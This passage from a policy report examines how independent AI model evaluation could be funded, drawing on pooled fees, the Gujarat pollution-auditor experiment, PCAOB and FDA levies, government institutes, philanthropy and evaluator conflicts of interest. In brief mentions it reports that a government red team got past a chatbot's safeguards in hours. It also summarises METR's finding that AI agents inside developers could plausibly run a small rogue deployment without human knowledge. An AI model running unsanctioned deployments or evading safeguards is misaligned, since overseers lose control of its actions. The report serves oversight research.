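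The designs differ most over who has to pay. Optional fees are easier to get through a legislature, and companies could start paying them sooner. But a developer that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out, and one that wants a favourable report can hire an evaluator itself. An optional pool therefore has to offer something that a privately purchased report lacks, which could be credibility with customers if they know the difference between an assigned auditor and a chosen one. A confident developer might then join to stand out, and people might start to wonder why others hadn't. This would work better if the clearinghouse published a list of its members.

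Garcia and Siegel Singh's clearinghouse would also have more power, because it decides both who may audit and who gets each audit. An auditor that offended it could lose its accreditation, its income or both. Kalkar and colleagues only partly separate these decisions, because their administrator is part of the designation body. A single organisation would be simpler to set up, though, and could act faster when a developer is waiting to release a model.

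Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. They conclude that Congress should make sure agencies can still oversee private auditors, even if the agencies can no longer be neutral technical judges. This argument somewhat weakens their own proposal, because a federal clearinghouse would face the same political pressure. An administration that couldn't change an auditor's findings could still influence which auditor got the job.

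### The Gujarat experiment

The main experimental evidence on centrally assigning and paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's environmental regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state had been required to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a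 textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating evaluators to keep them independent, but this history suggests that rotation does little if the company still picks each new one.

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

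- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's own. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

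Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the fall was among the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern fits with the regulator's behavior, which gave only the worst polluters much reason to fear an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened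 closure in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit.

The pollution result is weaker than the reporting result. A few plants with extreme readings account for much of it, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

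Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much central payment or random assignment contributed. The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception, because it began a year later. When it started, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, but it wasn't assigned at random, and something else could have changed between the two years. Tentative evidence suggests that the back-checks helped too. Auditors under the old system hadn't expected any, and their reports became more accurate after one.

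The parts also depend on one another. If the pool had paid auditors more without checking their readings, they could have taken the extra money and kept inventing results. If it had checked the readings but let plants choose their auditors, auditors could still have attracted work by being known as lenient. An AI fund that copied the central payment but cut retests to save money would omit one of the parts supported by some separate evidence.

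Retesting is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where the colleges could measure the same chemicals at the same outlet with the same equipment. Two competent AI evaluators may get different results because they prompt the model differently, give it different tools, or the second tests a newer version. An AI fund could still pay a bonus for accuracy on tests that it can repeat closely, such as whether a model can exploit a known set of software flaws. A bonus for agreement on vaguer questions might just teach evaluators to guess what others will say.

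The experiment also didn't test whether companies would keep paying into a fund that assigned them strict auditors, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. The system depended on statutory power. A plant that didn't submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, although about three in ten plants still failed to submit one in a given year. A voluntary consortium could adopt the new way of paying auditors, but not the penalties that gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up.

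Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but warned that these estimates rest on strong assumptions. They also thought the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Compulsory fees in audit, medicine and finance

The United States funds the oversight of financial auditors through a compulsory levy. In 2002, after accounting scandals such as Enron's, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects the firms that audit public companies. An annual accounting support fee pays for most of its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, must approve the fee and the board's budget, and the total fee can't exceed the board's recoverable expenses, according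 to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The 2026 fee was $306.0 million. Of that, $280.3 million came from public companies and the rest from brokers and dealers, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

A company's share of the fee depends on its stock-market value, and the smallest companies pay nothing. The fee is hard to avoid, partly because an auditor is not allowed to give a clean opinion to a client that is behind on it. The board has thousands of payers, so it depends little on any one of them. That independence would be hard to copy in an industry with five or six frontier developers.

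The levy is a limited precedent for an evaluation fund because it pays for inspecting the auditors, while each public company still chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its own auditor. Even a smaller reform, requiring companies to change auditors regularly, had failed, although three former SEC chairmen had recommended it to Congress. Kalkar and colleagues are therefore proposing an arrangement that the audit industry has never had.

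The PCAOB also now depends on the SEC, which approves its budget, instead of on the companies. CFO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the SEC approved a 2026 budget 9.4% below the previous year's and cut the pay of the board's chair by 52% and of its other members by 42%. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax" (King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). The board has since adopted a 2027 budget of $350 million, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). That would be about an eighth less than its 2025 budget of $399.7 million (Bramwell, *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025*, 2024).

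The SEC also appoints the board. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC chose a retired auditor from EY, one of the four largest audit firms, as the new chair. New administrations often replace board members, and a former auditor knows the work. In August 2026 the PCAOB published inspection reports showing striking improvements at the four largest firms. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that there is reason to suspect pressure on the inspectors to overlook those firms' faults. The firms may simply have become better at auditing, but a guaranteed levy hasn't protected the PCAOB from suspicions that it is becoming lenient.

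A company that pays the US drug-review fee can't choose who reviews its application. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and the Food and Drug Administration assigns its own staff to the review, with no rival agency available. But the company still designs and pays for the clinical trials, and the agency mostly reviews the evidence the company submits. An AI scheme on this model would let developers run most tests and charge them for a public check of the results. That would be cheaper than testing everything independently, but it would miss whatever the developer chose not to test.

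Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates targets for review times with the industry. An individual company can't withhold its fee over an unwelcome decision, but companies as a group can influence how the agency works at each renewal. A fund for AI evaluation would probably face similar demands for speed, since a delay of a few weeks matters more to a developer than to a drug company whose trials took years.

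Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can make a firm pay for a reviewer the firm did not choose, without using a pooled fund. It can order a "skilled person" review when it has concerns about a firm. According to Kalkar and colleagues, either the regulator or the firm appoints the outside reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. This suits investigations better than routine testing, because the regulator normally needs a reason to order a review. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea for panels that would reassess a disputed AI system, with a separately approved scope and budget. A consortium could write a similar power into its membership contract, but it could not impose a review on a non-member.

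### Whether a pool can last without a law

Suppose five developers share the $40 million budget according to size, paying 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. The table shows their fees, and what the remaining companies would pay to maintain the full budget if the largest ones left.

| Company | Share | Fee with all five | Fee if A leaves | Fee if A and B leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $16.0 million | (outside) | (outside) |
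| B | 30% | $12.0 million | $20.0 million | (outside) |
| C | 15% | $6.0 million | $10.0 million | $20.0 million |
| D | 10% | $4.0 million | $6.7 million | $13.3 million |
| E | 5% | $2.0 million | $3.3 million | $6.7 million |

If company A leaves and withdraws its $16 million, the other four companies have to raise their combined payment from $24 million to $40 million, so each fee rises by two thirds. If company B also leaves, the remaining three pay more than three times what they paid at the start.

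Whether they would do so depends on how much the tests are worth to them. In the earlier example, the tests were worth $75 million to the five companies together. If that value is also proportional to size, the four companies left after A's departure get $45 million of value for $40 million, which gives them a slim reason to continue. If B then leaves too, the other three get only $22.5 million of value for the same $40 million, and the pool collapses. The members could instead cut the budget to match their income, but without A's money they would have to cut it by 40%, and they might be tempted to start with retests.

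Company A therefore has a lot of influence without choosing an evaluator. It can't dismiss the evaluators who wrote a harsh report about its model, but it can tell the administrator that it is reconsidering its membership. The administrator, who has four other payers to think about, might then assign A a gentler evaluator next time. The pressure that used to fall on the evaluator would fall on the administrator, where outsiders would have more trouble seeing it.

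A contract could reduce this influence. Members might commit for three years, pay each year in advance and give twelve months' notice before leaving. A court could enforce those terms without new law. The fund could also cap each company's share at, say, 25% of the budget, but with only five members the others would have to pay more, and the smallest might be unable to afford it. Clothing brands already pay for factory safety in a similar way through the International Accord. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its fees follow a sliding scale and also depend on how many brands have signed, so a departure could raise the fees for those that stay. The same few companies would have to renew an AI contract each time it expired, and the largest would bargain hardest just before the deadline.

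A law would stop A from leaving the fund, though the PCAOB's experience suggests that the fund's managers would then worry about whoever approved their budget. This would probably still be an improvement, because the approving body would have less to gain than A from a lenient report on one particular model. It would also have to make its decisions in public, as the SEC does.

The closest voluntary precedent in AI is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in October 2023 with a little over $10 million from its founding companies and several philanthropic donors. Koivula and Tlaie note that an independent non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. Competing developers were therefore willing to pool money and let an independent body distribute it.

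But the fund gives grants for research, including work on better ways to evaluate models, and doesn't assign auditors to its donors. A grant for a new test rarely threatens a release date, and every donor can use the test afterwards, so the companies gave up little by letting someone else choose the recipients. In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, such grants would come from the account for shared methods, one of five accounts. The sums were also small. Even if the four founding companies had provided the whole $10 million, they would have given an average of about $2.5 million each, compared with the $16 million a year that company A would owe in the example.

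In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Forum expand the AI Safety Fund to provide initial funding for a pool that would select and pay evaluators. No such pool existed when Anthropic hired Accenture fourteen months later.

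## Public money: budgets, staff and matched funding

Britain set up a publicly funded institute to test advanced models in 2023, without waiting for a pooled fund, and the United States soon followed. A public institute doesn't depend on a developer for its next contract, so it avoids the main pressure on evaluators that companies pay. But it needs continued government support, including after a change of minister.

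### Why taxpayers might pay

A method for testing AI models is close to what economists call a public good. Many evaluators can use it at once without leaving less for others, and once it is published, it is hard to withhold from people who didn't pay. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

Companies will tend to underfund such methods even if none of them free-rides, because they count only their own share of the benefit, as they do with tests of their own models. Together they might turn down a method whose total benefit far exceeds its cost. A government can also count the public's share, and could reasonably fund the method from taxes.

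The argument is weaker for the test questions themselves, since evaluators have to keep some of them secret and go on writing new ones.

To judge whether a model would really help someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator needs to know which steps most people fail at, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Governments therefore have to be involved in such tests, though they don't have to run them all, because private evaluators can get security clearances too. The Washington think tank IFP expects the US testing centre, CAISI, to develop tests of this kind with other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the evidence.

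Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and argued that democratic institutions should do the checking. The Star published his comments in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

The main objection to public funding is that developers earn the profits and should bear the cost. Public testing can amount to free engineering help for products the companies then sell. The British institute's attack team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and it passes such findings to the companies so they can fix the flaws. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the newspaper that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". A government could answer much of this objection by paying for shared methods and classified work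 and charging each developer for tests of its own model, as the US drug regulator charges for reviews.

### What Britain and the United States spend

Before its latest increase, the AI Security Institute put its budget at £66 million a year, or about $88 million. It had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Much of the money comes from multi-year settlements. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's 2025 review of departmental budgets gave the institute £240 million.

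On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. It would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or by a little more than a third if spread over five.

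This spending has bought access that few others have. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it, and it published findings within six days of the announcement. But the institute has no regulatory power, and developers can decide what it sees. The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both may be true if companies share some methods and withhold the details, but outsiders can't tell how much is withheld.

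CAISI is much smaller. A group of US House members (2026) put its share of the budget at $10 million in an April letter asking for more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the administration's request for the next fiscal year, which began in October. IFP compared CAISI's funding with what its assigned tasks would cost.

| Annual amount | What it represents | Source |
|---|---|---|
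| $10 million | Congress's allocation for fiscal 2026 | US House members |
| $15 million | The same allocation plus half of a two-year, $10 million government loan | IFP |
| $26 million | Estimated cost of a minimal centre that runs basic evaluations | IFP |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of doing everything in the administration's AI plan | IFP |

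The request would therefore pay for roughly the minimal centre. It would raise CAISI's budget by $17 million but cut the laboratory programmes of NIST, its parent agency, by about $115 million overall.

Even the $84 million estimate may be low. IFP assumed that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year in pay and overheads, and that computing would add 8% to staff and overhead costs. That allows about $6 million a year for computing, which would pay for little testing if CAISI had to run large teams of AI agents through long tasks at market prices.

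Pay limits make hiring harder. The ordinary US federal scale stops at about $195,000 in Washington, and IFP argues that CAISI will need special authority to pay senior researchers more. The British institute has almost the same limit, £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders, yet it has recruited people who turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A low ceiling evidently doesn't prevent a government from building a strong team, although it may mean that many members stay only a few years.

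Working for the public can also mean giving up shares. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold an early stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026. Few people will make that sacrifice, and a consortium with strict conflict-of-interest rules would ask it of many of the best-qualified candidates.

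### When the government changes its mind

The US centre has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become a "pro-innovation" centre, and its work shifted towards national security and foreign models. More recently it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

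The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money.

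CAISI's purpose may be a deeper problem. Gates and Szakal's budget presentation says the extra money would pay for testing and help the centre speed up global adoption of American AI and American "marketplace dominance". A centre with both duties has a reason to test American products leniently. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated the American nuclear power industry, and Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

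Britain has also changed course, though less abruptly. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute reflected its focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The government said at the time that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which moved it further from the broad coverage of social harms that Gruetzemacher and colleagues had wanted. The institute has since moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and its technology chief, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. It still publishes despite being close to political leaders, but it shares much of its work only with selected agencies and companies.

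Congress could make the American centre more stable by writing it into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would do so and authorise funding. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

A statute might also give an agency less protection than it used to. Two lines of cases fit Garcia and Siegel Singh's claim that the Supreme Court has weakened agencies' independence. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Beginning with emergency orders in 2025, it also let the president remove members of independent commissions whom Congress had tried to protect from dismissal. Neither change matters much to CAISI, which writes no binding rules and belongs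 to a department whose secretary the president could always fire. Both matter more to proposals for stronger bodies, such as the federal agency Amodei wants or Garcia and Siegel Singh's clearinghouse. Congress could give the head of such a body a fixed term, but it might be unable to stop the president from ending that term early.

### Contributions of staff, models and credits

Governments can make small budgets go further by asking companies for goods and services instead of cash, as NIST does for its consortium. When NIST invited organisations to join in 2023, it asked them to offer expertise, models, data, infrastructure or meeting space. The federal law on the consortium's research agreements lets a government laboratory lend its partners staff and equipment but not give them money.

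Donated staff time keeps the consortium cheap and brings in knowledge that NIST couldn't afford to hire. It also favours members with people to spare. A large developer can assign three engineers to a working group for six months, while a small charity may manage a few hours a week, and whoever does the drafting has the most influence over the guideline. This influence is harder to trace than influence gained through a levy, which leaves a record of who paid what.

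Companies sometimes give public bodies cash as well. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research programme run by the AI Security Institute, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was about a fifth of a fund of more than £27 million. The institute also tests OpenAI's models, but the conflict of interest is modest because the gift funds research, not the testing team.

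Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab combines public and company resources on a larger scale. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from two developers. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. None of the companies' share is cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

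The lab's £300 million is therefore worth less than the same amount in cash. If supplying £1 of credits costs a developer 40p (an invented figure), the two companies spend £80 million to provide £200 million of credits. The lab can't use credits for salaries or laboratory equipment, and it can't spend OpenAI's credits on a competitor's model. Taxpayers will probably cover most of its other costs, at least until the government secures the philanthropic money it hopes for.

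The lab can reasonably rely on its donors' models because its job is to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines and treatments. The same deal would be riskier for an evaluation consortium. Its testers need free use of the models, but a developer that could withdraw its credits after a bad report would have as much influence over them as a paying client. A consortium would do better to require credits as a condition of testing, guarantee them by contract whatever the results, and raise the money for its staff elsewhere.

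### The Health Effects Institute

The best-known attempt to balance public and company money is the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit that studies how emissions affect health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers created it in 1980, and each side has traditionally provided about half of its core funding. The makers had a legal reason to take part, because the Clean Air Act barred them from fitting emission controls that posed an unreasonable risk to health. They needed evidence that the EPA would accept, and neither side trusted the other's studies.

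Neither funder runs the studies. An independent board oversees two committees of scientists with separate jobs:

1. The Research Committee chooses a question, invites proposals, selects a team and follows its progress.
2. The team submits a full report on its methods and results.
3. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the team, examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
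4. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, whether or not the results suit the funders. It doesn't recommend policies.

The split matters because people who chose a team and worked with it for years may be reluctant to admit that the study failed. Kalkar and colleagues propose that reviewers check a selection of completed AI evaluations. The Health Effects Institute reviews every study before publication, which is slower but always gives readers a second opinion.

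The institute's hardest test came from two studies it hadn't commissioned. The Harvard Six Cities study (1993) and an American Cancer Society study (1995) had linked fine airborne particles to early death, and the EPA relied on them when it set strict new limits in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis instead.

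The institute held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked samples of the original records, repeated the calculations and then tried many other ways of analysing the data. The Harvard researchers had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, and Krewski's team got 28%. For the Cancer Society study, the original figure was 17% and the team's was 18%. Most of the alternative methods also showed a link between pollution and death rates.

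The institute has also had to correct its own work. A large study it funded at Johns Hopkins University estimated that daily deaths rose by 0.41% for each increase of 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. In 2002 the researchers found that the default settings of a standard statistics program had inflated the result. The corrected analysis still found a link, but the increase was 0.27%, or 0.21% with a different method. The institute published the revised analysis in 2003 with a new commentary.

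Neither episode ended the political dispute. Opponents of the particle limits kept demanding the raw data, and in January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data weren't public. A federal court threw out the rule within weeks. But the reanalysis made it much harder to argue that the original researchers had made a mistake or invented their results.

An AI consortium could copy the two committees at little cost, but the funding would be harder to match. If Congress paid half of a $40 million budget, its $20 million would be twice CAISI's allocation for 2026. Equal shares also make the body dependent on both funders. If the government withdrew its half, the companies would be left paying for everything.

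Speed and access are bigger obstacles. The reanalysis took about three years, and most AI models would be obsolete by then. Krewski's team also worked from health records and air measurements that vehicle makers didn't control. A team rechecking an AI evaluation would need the developer to keep the same version of the model available and let outsiders use it again.

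## Philanthropic money and the independence of evaluators

Donors paid for much of the early independent testing of frontier models because few others would. Governments had no institutes for it before 2023, companies had little reason to pay for tests that might produce unwelcome findings, and nobody had set up a pooled fund to hire evaluators. Grants, like public money, free an evaluator from depending on a developer for its next contract. But donors have their own interests and opinions, and some have invested in the companies being evaluated.

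### What grants make possible

Donations can fund useful research that has no obvious buyer. According to METR's *Why donate?*, donations supported a randomised trial which found that experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company that sells such tools would have been unlikely to commission that trial. Donations also helped METR assess four competing developers at once, which each developer had little reason to pay for alone.

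Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies might deliberately cause harm. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

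METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but METR says they "had no editorial control". METR also stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Charnock and colleagues later proposed a similar compromise on publication.

METR has also published findings that a developer would not have wanted. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of AI that speeds up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The review evidently didn't end the relationship,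 since Anthropic gave METR the employee-like access five months later, although by then dropping a critic would have looked bad.

### Who pays, and on what terms

METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7% of it in contributions, and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending. It has hired more staff since, so its budget is probably larger now.

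METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR also lists as funders the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK's AI Security Institute and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. Barnes wrote earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

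METR accepts free use of AI developers' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it depends on the developers more for this free access than for money.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs benchmarks and tracks AI progress, depends far more on one donor. Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. The Coefficient grants listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* total about $47.8 million since June 2022, or roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount.

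Epoch also does paid work for developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it holds some chip and AI stocks. It reasons that the stocks would gain value in a future where AI matters most, which is when Epoch would need more money. This is a sensible hedge, but it also gives an organisation that measures AI progress a small financial interest in good news about that progress.

Two other evaluators charge the companies they work for. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced its largest round of grant funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, but it also sells consulting. It explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges to avoid subsidising private companies. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, at least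 until the field has better ways to pay them.

| Evaluator | What it takes from AI companies | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free use of models, but no money | Refuses donations from frontier developers' staff |
| Epoch AI | Fees for some projects | Looks for full editorial independence over published work |
| FAR.AI | Fees, with discounts for non-profits and public bodies | Several large donors |
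| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | No pay that depends on results, and no other grants or investments from companies it tests |

### Investors, charities and evaluators

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced the links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

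Some of the links are between people. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the Forum's members, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked at Longview Philanthropy. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, the non-profit evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum. METR's 2024 tax filing also lists Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, as a director.

Some of the money behind AI evaluators comes from early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first big funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google also invested. Tallinn has donated to Epoch directly and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Epoch and METR. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of Coefficient Giving's money. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which has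 also donated to both evaluators.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with similar ties paid for the groups that inspected them. Few would call those inspectors independent. The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, but the direction of the bias is less clear in AI. An oil investor would presumably want mild reports. Many donors to AI safety give because they fear AI, so they might prefer alarming reports, and a donor who also owns Anthropic shares could have both motives.

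The links give donors opportunities to influence evaluators, but they don't show that any donor changed a report. METR criticized Anthropic in May, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that money from Anthropic's investors buys Anthropic kind treatment. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some investors had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and answered that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. Public trust depends partly on how the arrangement looks to people who can't check what donors and evaluators say to each other.

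Donors' staff can also have conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from Coefficient's grants. Coefficient says these ties can provide useful context. They could also make it harder for a grant officer to stop funding a friend's weak project, or for an evaluator to criticise another group that relies on the same donor.

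### The dispute over effective altruism

Much of this giving comes from effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out where money and effort will do the most good. Many of them rank catastrophe from advanced AI among the world's most important problems. METR's mission centres on whether developers might lose control of their systems. Donors with this outlook affect which tests exist, even if they never interfere with a test.

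In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty audits and assessments published in a decade on AI systems already in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. A system in one Latin American country scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk. Their organisation, Eticas, audited it and found that in practice it detected poverty and often scored children unlike any in its training data. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but it has never been published.

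Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that "capacity follows funded demand", and that almost nobody with influence over these systems requires or pays for an audit. They have a stake in the conclusion because Eticas does such audits. They also say that government safety institutes concentrate on frontier models, so philanthropists can't be the only cause of the imbalance. They propose that development banks and foundations that fund AI projects make independent evaluation a condition of the money.

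Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading developers. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and an Anthropic employee had just left to join METR.

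These complaints suggest opposite biases. People who distrust effective altruists tend to expect evaluators to exaggerate their warnings about AI, while people who worry about ties to the companies expect leniency. An evaluator could be suspected of both over the same report, and neither suspicion would be easy to disprove.

METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and repeated that it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials also said that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing its models. Anthropic requires evaluators to have both expertise and independence, and few people have much of both. Banning everyone who has worked for a developer would exclude many people who know where to look for problems.

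These conflicts are common because the field is small, but they can still do harm, and some are easier to prevent than others. Evaluators can't easily avoid hiring former lab employees, but they can usually keep an employee off a report about that person's old team.

### What conflict-of-interest rules can fix

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 deals mainly with pressure from developers. Its signatories want limits on business ties and payment, and they want developers to use several evaluators with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree. They also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A grant can meet that last condition better than a contract with the developer, because the developer can't cancel the grant. But the letter's specific limits on ownership and business ties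 apply to frontier developers, not to donors who own shares in them.

The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025 and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's checks are too narrow. For example, evaluators must say whether any staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor. The question misses people who left a developer a month earlier or are discussing a job there. During METR's assessment of Anthropic ahead of the company's planned stock-market listing, one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No".

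Medical research has stricter rules on past ties. The journal PNAS considers competing interests from the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. AI evaluators could easily adopt a similar period, though it would produce long lists of disclosures because so many people in the field have changed jobs.

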